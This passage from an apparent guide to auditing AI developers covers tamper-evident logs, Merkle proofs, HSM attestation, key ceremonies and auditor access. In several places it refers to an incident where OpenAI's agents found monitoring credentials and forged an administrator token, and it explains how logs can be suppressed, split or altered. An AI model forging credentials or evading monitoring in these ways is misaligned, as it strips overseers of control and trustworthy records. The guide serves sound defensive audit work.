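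Signs of concealment include a ticket history showing that someone wrote the ticket in June and dated it March, a ten-minute gap in the log around the token's creation, and an account name that closely resembles that of a real backup service. PCAOB notes that an irregularity ordinarily requires the auditor to consider the implications more broadly than an error does. An auditor who finds such signs should stop asking the engineer's team for exports and get copies of the records from systems that the team can't edit. The auditor should report to the board or its audit committee, because the engineer's manager may be involved. The auditor also has to repeat, with better evidence, any earlier test that relied on records the engineer could alter, even if that test found no problems.

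The auditor shouldn't infer concealment from a missing ticket alone. The PCAOB points out that a payment with no evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised, and a manager may well have approved an access token over the phone. But the procedure required a record, so the missing ticket is still a deviation, even if someone writes one now.

GAO asks auditors to describe each finding by its criteria, condition, cause and effect. For the Friday token, the procedure required approval before use (the criterion), and the token worked for an hour without approval (the condition). The effect is what the token allowed, such as switching off the monitoring, even if nobody did so. Developers will often want to give "human error" as the cause, and the auditor should then ask why one person's error was enough to create an administrator token.

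## Checking that the logs are complete and unaltered

Nearly every test of authorisation relies on logs, and an administrator who can create a token without approval can often delete the log entry for it too. Developers can store the logs where few people can change them, and they can use cryptography to let an outsider detect changes. An auditor should test both, because storage settings are easy to get wrong and the cryptography won't reveal a change unless someone runs the verification checks.

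### Storing logs out of administrators' reach

A developer should promptly copy log entries to a system that the administrators under audit don't control. NIST has a control on this, and STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* gives the reason that an intruder who takes over the audited system should not also get its audit records. AWS's *Security OU*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a separate cloud account that only collects logs and backups.

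To test the separation, the auditor lists everyone who can administer the log account, including those with indirect access, and checks whether any of them also administer the vault, the identity provider or the model servers. If staff sign in to the log account through the company's ordinary identity provider, that provider's administrators can probably give themselves access. At OpenAI, the agents found credentials for the security monitoring tool in the same vault as hundreds of other secrets.

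Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted for a set time. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In compliance mode, no user can delete a locked file or shorten its lock, not even the account's root user (its most powerful login). The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole account. In governance mode, anyone with a particular permission can override the lock, and AWS's web console requests the override by default. A developer could truthfully call its logs "locked" in either mode, so the auditor has to ask which mode it uses and who can delete the account.

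Trying to delete a test file is a good way to check the lock, but the engineer has to request the permanent deletion of a specific version, which AWS should refuse. An ordinary delete request succeeds even on a locked file, because AWS keeps the locked version and hides it behind a marker. AWS also lets people save a new file under the same name as a locked one. An auditor who opens the log in the usual way would then read the replacement, so it is safer to list every version and read the oldest.

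The lock also has to last long enough for the audit, and 90 days is too short if the audit covers twelve months. Settings on an individual file override the default for the storage area, so the auditor should check the dates on the files themselves. AWS suggests a legal hold for files that an upcoming audit needs. The hold has no end date, but anyone with the right permission can remove it.

AWS warns that people with full rights over CloudTrail, its service for recording administrative actions, can disable or reconfigure the most important auditing functions, and recommends giving those rights to as few people as possible. NIST's catalogue, in Open Security Architecture's copy, has an optional control that requires two people to authorise moving or deleting audit records. The auditor checks that nobody with these rights also issues credentials, and asks someone who has them to try deleting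 a test record alone. myctrl.tools, a site about NIST's controls, lists commands that print the current values of several relevant settings. The auditor also needs a record of how the settings changed during the audit period.

If someone stops the logging, an alert should reach a person who can respond. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists an alert for disabling the logging of requests to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them. It also lists a more general alert for requests that stop or delete logs, but that one fires only if the software classifies the request as anomalous, so an administrator who pauses logging every month for maintenance might never trigger it.

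*AWS CloudTrail Log Suspended*, by the log-search software company Elastic, gives stricter advice. Planned stops in logging are rare, so the developer should get an alert for every stop and match it to a maintenance ticket. Elastic also recommends searching for sensitive activity around the time of the stop, such as changes to permissions. An auditor can test this by having someone stop logging in a test account with the same rules as the real one and timing how long the security team takes to ask why.

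### Hashes and hash chains

Write-once storage depends on the storage company and its settings working correctly. With a tamper-evident log, the auditor can check the records themselves.

The basic tool is a hash, a short value that a program computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one log entry or a year of them. Changing a single letter of the input produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who keeps the hash of a log file can therefore tell later whether somebody has edited the file.

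A hash chain can reveal that a log entry was deleted even if its hash was deleted too, which separate hashes can't do. Each new hash is computed from the new entry and the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on every entry before it. Deleting entry 40 of 500 therefore changes the correct value of every later hash. An administrator with enough access could recompute them all and produce a consistent chain, but its final hash would differ from the one the auditor recorded beforehand. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the administrator's control holds a copy of a recent hash.

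CloudTrail has an optional feature that works this way. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that every hour the service delivers a digest, a file containing the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with its own key, so a developer's administrator can't forge one. It delivers a digest even after an hour with no activity, so inactivity can't explain a missing digest.

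AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* points out that turning on integrity validation doesn't check the logs; someone has to run the check. That should be the auditor, since an engineer could edit the output before sending it. AWS supplies a command that starts from the newest digest and works backwards. It covers one AWS region at a time and works only on files still in their original location. If the developer hands over copies, the auditor needs a different tool, and AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains how to write one.

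An invalid digest is a bigger problem than it looks in the output, because the command can't check the log files that the digest lists. In one of AWS's own examples, 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files are valid, but the 63 presumably don't include the files from the hour covered by the invalid digest. The auditor has no evidence about what happened in that hour.

Some other results also need an explanation:

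| What the auditor finds | Innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A missing digest | A delivery fault, which AWS will try to repair | Look for delivery errors and run the check again later |
| A digest in mid-period with no link to an earlier one | The developer had only just switched validation on | Find out who had stopped logging or validation, and for how long |
| A log file that no digest lists | AWS delivered it late and will list it in a later "backfill" digest | Leave it out of the tests until a digest lists it |

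An auditor can easily overlook a digest with no link to an earlier one, because the chains on both sides of the break can be valid. In an example from AWS, a customer switches validation off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January. No digest covers the log files from those eight days, so an administrator with write access to the storage could edit them without validation detecting the changes. The validation command's summary shows the dates the auditor requested and the dates for which it found results, and comparing the two may be the quickest way to notice that the chain ended early.

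The command also does not check any file that no digest lists. An auditor who loads everything in the log folder into a spreadsheet could therefore include a forged file. The detailed output names each file that passed, and the auditor should use only those.

A clean result shows that nobody changed the files after AWS delivered them. According to AWS, a validated log can also show that particular credentials performed particular actions, but it doesn't show who used those credentials. The check can't reveal tampering by AWS itself, and it doesn't cover a vault or login system that the developer runs on its own machines with separate logging.

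### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, the auditor has to process every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving one random event is in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, while their prototype did it with 3 kilobytes.

The prototype used a form of Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

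A four-entry tree is small enough to work by hand with a toy hash. Suppose that two hashes are joined by adding 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and keeping the last two digits. The hashes of the four entries are simply made up:

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: create a deployment token | | 12 |
| Entry 2: revoke a researcher's key | | 45 |
| Entry 3: create an administrator account | | 78 |
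| Entry 4: rotate a signing key | | 36 |
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 78 + 7 × 36 = 486 | 86 |
| Root | 3 × 51 + 7 × 86 = 755 | 55 |

Suppose the auditor already has the root, 55, and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The developer sends entry 3, the hash of entry 4 (36), and the hash of the first pair (51). The auditor hashes entry 3 to get 78, joins 78 with 36 to get 86, and joins 51 with 86 to get 55, which matches the root. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the auditor to see the other three entries. If someone had reworded entry 3 so that its hash became 79, the same steps would have given 76 instead of 55.

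A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the log had only its first three entries last month. Joining 51 with 78 gave a root of 99 (3 × 51 + 7 × 78 = 699, keeping the last two digits), and the auditor kept that root. This month the developer reports a root of 55 and sends 51, 78 and 36 as proof. The auditor joins 51 with 78 and gets last month's 99. They join 78 with 36 to get 86, then 51 with 86 to get this month's 55. Since the same hashes produce both roots, the first three entries haven't changed.

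Suppose someone had altered entry 2 during the month, so that its hash became 47. The first pair would then hash to 65, and the new root would be 97. If the developer sent 65 as part of the proof, the auditor would calculate the new root correctly but get 41 instead of 99 for the old one. If the developer sent 51, the old root would be right and the new one wrong. With two-digit hashes, a dishonest developer could quickly find numbers that happen to fit, but with 32-byte hashes the search is infeasible.

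Real logs also distinguish entries from pairs of hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a design in which the software puts one fixed byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair. Otherwise, someone could try to pass off a joined pair of hashes as a log entry.

These proofs stay small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a log a thousand times longer needs about 30. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for the same million-entry log needs at most 21 hashes. Speed shouldn't be a problem either. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while the 8.7 million hourly tokens in the earlier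 example come to about one every two seconds.

An inclusion proof can't show that something is absent from the log. To confirm that nobody created a second administrator account, the auditor has to download every entry, recompute the root and search the entries. In Crosby and Wallach's alternative, the software labels each branch of the tree with the kinds of event it contains. The developer can then prove that it has handed over every entry of one kind without revealing the rest, provided the labels on the original entries were right.

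An auditor who receives roots regularly can also detect backdated records. If the log had 38,000 entries when the auditor received a root on 1 June, then somebody added entry 38,500 after that, even if it contains a ticket dated March. Developers therefore have a good reason to log approvals as well as credential changes.

Crosby and Wallach stress that none of this works without frequent checks. An administrator can rewrite an entry undetected until an outsider holds a root that covers it. If the auditor collects a root once a year, most entries stay open to alteration for months. If a program sends the auditor a root every hour, entries stay open for at most an hour.

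### Showing different logs to different people

A developer could present a "split view" by keeping two logs, one for its own security staff that includes an unapproved administrator account and one for the auditor that omits it. As long as entries are only added to each log, and never changed or removed, every inclusion and consistency proof the auditor asks for will succeed. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log operator could defeat their checks this way, and they leave the remedy out of their design.

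Two people with different versions of the log would discover the mismatch if they compared roots for the same number of entries. Crosby and Wallach therefore suggest that the log's users pass the roots they receive to several auditors, or that the operator publish each root where everyone can see it. An AI developer's auditor could do a simple version of this by emailing the latest root to a regulator who also receives one.

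A witness is an outside organisation that keeps a record of the last log root it saw and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof between the two. The auditor accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it, so a developer that wanted to maintain two logs would need enough signatures on both.

The number of signatures the auditor requires determines how many witnesses must cheat to create a split view. If there are n witnesses and the auditor requires k signatures, two conflicting roots would need k signatures each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness could be enough. With a threshold of four, three would have to cheat, but if two witnesses are offline, the auditor can't accept any new root until one comes back.

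Witnesses handle only roots and proofs, so a developer doesn't have to show them its log. However, a proof can contain the hash of a single entry, and someone who guessed the entry's exact wording could confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

Witnesses who are independent of the developer are harder to find. A university, an insurer and a rival AI company would be better witnesses than three of the developer's suppliers. Witnesses also don't judge what a log contains, so they would sign the root of a log full of unapproved accounts as long as the log properly extended its previous version.

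### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, which records in public logs the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. Before public logs existed, the bank might never have found out.

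Under Certificate Transparency, a certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include it. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now normally reject a public certificate without timestamps from at least two logs. Website owners, or services working for them, check the logs for certificates the owners didn't request. If a log signs a timestamp but can't later supply an inclusion proof, that is evidence against the log. Laurie and colleagues' version 2.0 is an experimental specification, but the public logs mostly use the first version or a newer variant. The proofs are much the same, and the mailing-list thread *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025) links to checking code that works with both.

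In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec's first review counted 23 such test certificates, but Google found several more in the logs within a few minutes, and Symantec's count eventually rose into the thousands. Auditors should therefore consider that a developer's own count of its unapproved credentials may be too low.

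More recently, between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, which Cloudflare was monitoring, but its alerts missed them. Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after someone raised the matter on a mailing list.

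Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. An AI developer could log every token its issuers create and have its systems refuse any token that arrives without an inclusion proof. An intruder with a stolen signing key, like OpenAI's agents, could then use a forged token only after adding it to the log, where somebody could find it. The log would need its own signing key, stored separately, or the intruder could forge the proof as well. The auditor would also have to test that the systems refuse unlogged tokens, since any system that skips the check would accept forged tokens.

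### Events that never reach the log

A tamper-evident log reliably preserves its entries, but those entries may be false or incomplete. If an administrator creates a token and the vault never sends an entry to the log, the tree shows no gap and every proof still succeeds. An administrator who controls the vault's software could make it skip certain entries or record a change under a colleague's name. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that insiders may act without logging what they do, and that a malicious source can insert garbage. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that can rule out significant deception by the developer, and consider such audits not yet feasible.

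The auditor can test whether the logging works with known events. Someone performs harmless actions, such as creating a test token, failing a login or revoking a key, and the auditor writes down the time of each. The auditor then checks that each action appears in the log with the correct name, time and details. If entries are lost at random, the rule of thumb for clean samples applies, so finding all of about 30,000 test events gives 95% confidence that the system loses fewer than one entry in 10,000. A test that large is feasible only if a program creates the events.

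Varying how the events happen is just as important. An administrator can often create the same account through a web page, a script, a recovery tool or a direct edit to the database, and the software may log only some of these. The auditor should have an engineer try each method. If a direct edit to the database leaves no log entry, people could use it to create credentials without a record, and the auditor needs to find out who can make such edits.

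Seeded events reveal faults well but often miss deliberate tampering, because an insider who suppresses only his own entries will leave the auditor's alone. It helps if the test tokens look ordinary and nobody who runs the logging knows about them. Otherwise, the insider could stop filtering during the test and resume afterwards.

To catch selective omissions, the auditor needs a record that the insider doesn't control. AWS keeps 90 days of history for administrative actions whether or not the customer has set up permanent logging. The auditor can compare this with the developer's own log files, and any action that appears only in AWS's history needs an explanation. The history doesn't cover every type of event, and an auditor who relies on it has to copy it at least every 90 days. An outside login service should also have a record of each new administrator, and a company that received requests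 signed with the developer's API key may have logged the key's identifier.

This comparison is weakest for systems that the developer runs entirely itself, such as a vault on its own servers, because no supplier sees what happens inside them. Some hardware can sign a statement about the keys it holds, which gives the auditor one source that the vault's administrators can't rewrite. Otherwise, the auditor has to compare the tokens the vault issued with those that other systems accepted. If the same person can edit both sets of logs, a match between them is not evidence that either is complete.

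## Proving that a key was changed without revealing it

An auditor needs evidence of a key rotation that doesn't reveal the key. Comparing the old and new secrets would be the simplest check, but it would give the auditor working keys to the developer's systems, which a thief could then steal from the auditor. The evidence should show that the key is new, that nobody could have copied it when the developer made it, and that systems now accept it in place of the old one, but no single method shows all three.

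### Fingerprints and public keys

Many cryptographic keys come in pairs. The private key makes signatures and must stay secret, while the public key checks those signatures and can be shared with anyone, because nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from it. A public key's fingerprint is usually its hash. If the fingerprint of a login service's public key changes between January and June, the service's signing key has changed.

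The auditor can also check that the developer holds the private key. The auditor picks a random number, the developer's system signs it, and the auditor checks the signature with the public key. The number must be new each time, because otherwise the developer could send a signature saved from an earlier audit.

Live systems are the best source of public keys. A secure web server presents its public key to anyone who connects, and many login services publish their current signing keys at a fixed web address. A program that fetches these keys every hour gives the auditor a dated record of which ones were in use, without help from the developer's staff.

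The auditor should compute the fingerprint from the key itself, not from the certificate that contains it. A team can renew a certificate without changing the key. The renewed certificate has a new serial number and expiry date, which give it a new fingerprint, so the renewal looks like a rotation even though anyone who stole the old private key can still use it.

The replacement key may not be newly generated. An engineer could have created it two years ago and left it in a shared folder ever since, and an auditor couldn't tell this from its fingerprint.

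Passwords and API keys usually have no public half, so the fingerprint has to be a hash of the secret itself. This is safe if the secret is long and random. A random 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine trying ten billion a second, which a single good graphics card could do, would need about 10^21 years to try them all. A password of eight lower-case letters has only 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible values, which the same machine could try in 21 seconds. An auditor's spreadsheet of plain password hashes is therefore nearly as sensitive as the passwords. Mixing a random value into each password before hashing doesn't help much if the spreadsheet also lists the random values, since a thief can mix them into the guesses.

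A keyed hash is safer. The developer computes each fingerprint with an extra secret key that stays in an HSM, so the auditor can compare January's fingerprints with June's but can't test guesses. But changing the HSM's key would change every fingerprint, even if no password had changed. To catch this, the auditor can include the same few made-up passwords in both rounds and check that their fingerprints match.

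### HSM attestation

An HSM can supply evidence of where a key came from. During production, the manufacturer gives each device its own private key and signs a certificate for that key. The developer's staff can later have the HSM generate a new key, such as a token-signing key, and attest to it by signing a statement with the device's own key. The statement contains the new public key and the properties of the private key. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signed statement, so the auditor doesn't need access to the HSM.

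Formats differ between manufacturers, but the auditor's checks are much the same:

| What the auditor checks | What could otherwise be wrong |
|---|---|
| The signatures lead back to a public key that the auditor got from the manufacturer | The developer could have invented the device |
| The public key in the statement is the one that live systems trust | The statement could describe a different key |
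| The HSM generated the key and did not import it | Someone could still have the file it came from |
| The private key was never exportable in readable form | Someone could have exported it before locking it |
| The device's software has no known serious flaw | An intruder could have extracted the key |

The check on imports is easy to overlook. If an engineer creates a key on a laptop and loads it into an HSM, the HSM can block any later export. The statement "This key cannot be exported" would then be true, even though the laptop may still hold a copy.

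Attestation statements often lack a reliable creation date, so an HSM may produce a valid statement in June for a key that it generated in 2021. The auditor can narrow the date by listing every key in the HSM at each snapshot, including unused keys. A key that is missing in January and present in June is probably new, unless somebody restored it from a backup.

Backups also complicate the claim that a key can't leave the device. Most organisations can't risk losing an important key when one machine fails, so they let the HSM copy it, encrypted, to another HSM. The auditor should ask for a list of the backup devices and find out who could restore the key on a device of their own.

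All of this depends on the manufacturer, which has to keep its own signing key safe because a thief could use it to forge statements for devices that don't exist. Its software also has to report the properties of keys correctly, and its random numbers have to be unpredictable. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon chips had for years generated flawed keys that let attackers work out the private key from the public one. Around 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained such chips. An attestation from one of these chips could have been completely accurate even though the key was unsafe.

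Attestation works well for large numbers of keys because a program can check thousands of statements in minutes. Cloud companies charge very roughly a dollar or two a month to keep a key in an HSM, so most of the expense is in adapting old systems to use HSMs. But an HSM can't attest to a password a person chose, or to an API key an outside company generated on its own servers.

### A witnessed ceremony for the internet's root key

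A key ceremony is a planned event at which several people create or use a key in front of witnesses. The best-documented example protects the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numeric addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let a computer check that nobody has altered the answer it receives. The root of the system signs a record of .org's key, and .org signs a record of example.org's key, so a computer that trusts the root's key can check any signed name below it.

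The DNS root has two keys with different operators, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Verisign, a US company, signs the root's records with one. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the other, which signs only keys. The ceremonies described here protect ICANN's key. IANA, the arm of ICANN that manages that key, publishes the rules.

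Using the key takes at least seven people from four roles, under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), and IANA's 2025 edition keeps this rule. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes what each person does:

| Role | People needed | What they hold or do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Runs the ceremony and holds a guard key to the safe deposit boxes |
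| Internal witness | 1 | Confirms that everyone followed the procedure |
| Safe controller | 2 | One can open the safe with the HSMs, the other the safe with the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officer | 3 of 7 | Each holds a second key to one box, which contains a smartcard for activating the HSM |

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires every smartcard to use the PIN 11223344, and publishes that PIN. This hardly matters, because a thief would also need three cards from locked boxes inside a safe inside a guarded room, but an auditor working from a password checklist would report it as a serious weakness.

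IANA claims that if 5% of the people involved were dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to get through would be below one in a million. Suppose there are two people available for each of the four posts other than crypto officer, which is the minimum that IANA requires. The chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. The chance of both is:

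0.0975^4 × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000034

That is about one in three million, so IANA's arithmetic is correct. But it assumes that people turn dishonest independently. If one employer controlled everyone except the crypto officers, only the officers could prevent a conspiracy, and the chance would rise to about one in 270. This is why it matters that the crypto officers have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. If an AI developer filled all seven crypto officer positions with its own employees, the ceremony could look the same but would give outsiders much less assurance.

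IANA's security staff write a script before each ceremony. To create a key, the participants activate one HSM, generate the key and announce its fingerprint to the witnesses. They export the public key, back up the private key in encrypted form and deactivate the HSM. Then they restore the backup to the other HSMs on site. The computer used with the HSM has no network connection.

IANA's staff carry additional encrypted copies of the key to a second site. If the chain of custody breaks on the way, IANA's policy is to treat the key as compromised and not use it. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for backups of its own signing keys.

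Cameras record all physical access. Staff check the logs after every ceremony, keep them on site for at least a year and then archive them for at least ten more. An accounting firm independent of both ICANN and Verisign audits the whole process every year, and IANA publishes the report. Verisign (2025) published an outside auditor's opinion that the controls over its part of the system were effective throughout 2024.

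Outside witnesses also attend IANA's key ceremonies, and IANA counts an auditor as one of them. They need an escort at all times, and auditors may not hold any of the keys or cards. Anyone who attended can later compare the fingerprint read aloud at the ceremony with that of the key that signs the DNS root. This links the key in use to the ceremony they watched, which a fingerprint alone can't do. But nobody in the room can see inside the HSM, so they still have to trust its manufacturer.

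### How the root key was replaced

IANA generated the first root key in June 2010, and ICANN planned to replace it in October 2017. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, had to trust the new key before the switch. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that reports from resolvers in 2017 were noisy, and some apparently showed only the old key. ICANN postponed the change by a year and contacted software makers who had not yet added the new key. The switch took place on 11 October 2018, with a few disruptions that better preparation could have prevented.

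In May 2026, ICANN (2026) announced a second switch for 11 October. It went ahead at 14:00 UTC that day. On 15 October, ICANN reported that the switch had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of effects on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The rotation isn't finished, though, as the dates in IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* show:

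| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Generate the new key | 26 April 2024 |
| Publish it beside the old one | 11 January 2025 |
| Start signing with it | 11 October 2026 |
| Revoke the old key | 11 January 2027 (planned) |
| Remove the old key from the root | 22 March 2027 (planned) |
| Delete the old private key | 29 April 2027 (planned) |

Before testing the last of these steps, an auditor would have to settle when the old key is due to be destroyed. Under IANA's policy, staff destroy an old key at the next ceremony after it has been out of service for 30 days. Counting from 11 October, that would be the ceremony of 12 November 2026. But the old key still has to sign its own revocation, and under the 2020 practice statement the period starts when the key is removed from the root, so destruction in April 2027 would be on time.

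The rotation was late. The 2020 statement schedules a replacement as required or after five years of operation, and the old key had signed for eight. Wessels and Arends blame the pandemic, which disrupted the ceremonies, and the ageing HSMs. IANA generated a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer would soon stop supporting the HSMs. The ceremonies ensured that each key was properly made, but not that it was replaced on time. Microsoft's signing key was overdue as well. Unlike Microsoft, IANA has published the status of all its root keys, so anyone could see how old the current one was.

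Getting every system to stop trusting an old key is also slow. About 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still list the 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. This is probably harmless, since IANA scheduled the deletion of the private key at two ceremonies that year. An auditor can watch someone erase a key from an HSM but can't prove that no other copy exists, so checking that systems reject the old key is essential.

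### Certificate authorities

Certificate authorities, the companies that issue website certificates, have to hold key ceremonies too. The CA/Browser Forum, where they and the browser makers agree on rules, requires a certificate authority to follow a written script when it generates a root key. A qualified auditor must either watch the process or have a video of all of it to review, then report on whether the authority followed the script and protected the key.

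An AI developer could adopt this rule without building anything like IANA's facilities. For the few signing keys at the top of its systems, the auditor would watch the developer generate each key or review a recording afterwards. A recording is cheaper and easier to schedule, but the auditor has to check that it has no cuts and that the fingerprint on the screen matches the key in use. The developer should keep the recording for as long as the key is in service, because next year's auditor may be from a different firm.

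### Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Attestations and ceremonies provide evidence about particular keys, but an auditor may also want to test a policy across thousands of secrets and approvals that the developer won't show to anyone. Two newer techniques could help.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program isolated from the rest of the machine and its administrator. The processor can sign a statement containing the hash of the program it ran. The auditor and the developer could agree on a program that reads every old and new secret, checks each change against the approvals, and outputs a line such as "1,425 rotations, 2 reused secrets, 3 without approval". The auditor would check the signed statement to confirm that the agreed program produced that line, without seeing any secrets.

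This check is less reliable if the developer owns the machine that runs it. In 2025, academic researchers used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys that some Intel processors use to sign statements about what program they are running. A dishonest developer could do the same and forge a clean result. Running the program on hardware that a third party controls would be safer, but the developer would have to send its secrets there.

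A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A small example shows how a developer can prove that it knows a secret number. All the results are remainders after dividing by 23, except in the third step:

1. The secret is 7. The developer has already published 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13.
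2. The developer picks a random number, 5, and sends 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9. The auditor replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The developer adds the random number to the challenge times the secret, 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the developer divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 4.
4. The auditor calculates 2^4 = 16, and then 9 × 13^3 = 19,773, which also leaves 16. The two match, so the proof succeeds.

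The random 5 keeps the developer's answer from revealing the secret. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer for only one of the 11 possible challenges, so they would have a 1 in 11 chance of succeeding. With numbers of realistic size, the chance is negligible.

An auditor who only wants to know whether the developer holds a private key can ask for a digital signature, which doesn't reveal the key. Zero-knowledge proofs are useful for more complicated claims. If the auditor has the root hash of the developer's change log, the developer could prove that every rotation in the log had approval from someone other than the engineer who made it, without revealing any names or systems. It could also prove that each new password differed from the last and had at least 16 characters. The developer couldn't prove from a password alone that somebody had chosen it at random, because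 a string like "aaaaaaaaaaaaaaaa" would also meet the length requirement.

Neither an enclave program nor a zero-knowledge proof can reveal a change that nobody logged. The program can check only the records it receives, and the proof covers only the log that was hashed.

Related systems already work on a large scale. Since 2019, Google has let people check whether a login appears among more than four billion leaked ones without revealing the login to Google. Its Wallet app uses zero-knowledge proofs to let people show they are old enough for a service without giving their date of birth. But no AI developer appears to have a working system of either kind for proving it rotated its credentials, so there are no figures for what one would cost.

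The main obstacle would probably be getting a dozen different systems to record changes in a form that one program could read, and then having experts check that program. Computing time would probably matter less. A laptop could check 2,000 changes in about a second, so even a zero-knowledge proof that took 10,000 times as long would finish in under three hours.

Most discussion of these tools in AI auditing concerns access to models. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists secure enclaves among the ways to protect a model while outsiders test it. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to pilot the most demanding kinds of audit. Credential rotation would suit such a pilot, since it is much easier to write a program that checks whether two secrets differ than one that checks whether a model is safe.

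### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on how many keys there are and how much damage each could do:

| Method | Suitable number of keys | Main cost | Who or what the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Any | A script | The source of the fingerprints |
| HSM attestation | Thousands | HSMs, and adapting systems to use them | The HSM's manufacturer |
| Witnessed ceremony | A few | Staff time and a secure room | The participants and the HSM's manufacturer |
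| Secure enclave | Thousands, in principle | Building and reviewing the program | The processor's manufacturer and whoever holds the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Thousands, in principle | Specialist engineering | The proof software and the underlying log |

IANA usually holds four key ceremonies a year. The hypothetical developer with 1,425 rotations in six months would need about eight a day if it held one for each rotation. If each ceremony took ten people a full day, the developer would need 80 people working on nothing else.

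IANA can manage with so few ceremonies because its key signs only other keys. At a typical ceremony, IANA signs a set of Verisign's keys that will last for three months, and Verisign then signs the root's records without a ceremony. An AI developer could likewise create one top-level key in front of an outside auditor and use it a few times a year to approve the keys that issue tokens. The token-issuing keys would stay in HSMs that can attest to them, and the developer could replace those keys as often as it liked.

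However, a ceremony is too slow for an emergency. IANA aims to be able to publish a temporary replacement for a compromised key within 48 hours. OpenAI's agents were using their forged administrator token half an hour after making it. A developer therefore needs a way to make its systems reject a stolen key within minutes, even if the witnessed replacement takes days.

An unauthorized person can still gain control of a correctly made key, and neither an attestation nor a recording of the key's creation shows who used it afterwards. The root key is unusual because it is used only at ceremonies, with three crypto officers present for as long as the HSM is active. This isn't possible for a key that signs thousands of tokens an hour. If an intruder gets permission to use the HSM, the attestation will still be valid, and the auditor will have to check the logs for signatures the intruder made.

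## What auditors are allowed to see, and what each restriction costs

An auditor can run these tests only on the records and systems that the developer opens to them. The best public evidence of how much a developer will open comes from OpenAI, which gave outside researchers access several times in 2026 to study how its models behave and how it monitors them. The researchers were not there to study how it manages credentials, but a credential auditor could face the same restrictions.

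Some reviews involve no visit. For a review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received access to the model over the internet, a set-up guide, and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. That may be enough to measure what a model can do, but a credential auditor with the same access would have only the developer's own account of its procedure.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work at its offices. The review was planned for two days but took six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test they were taking.

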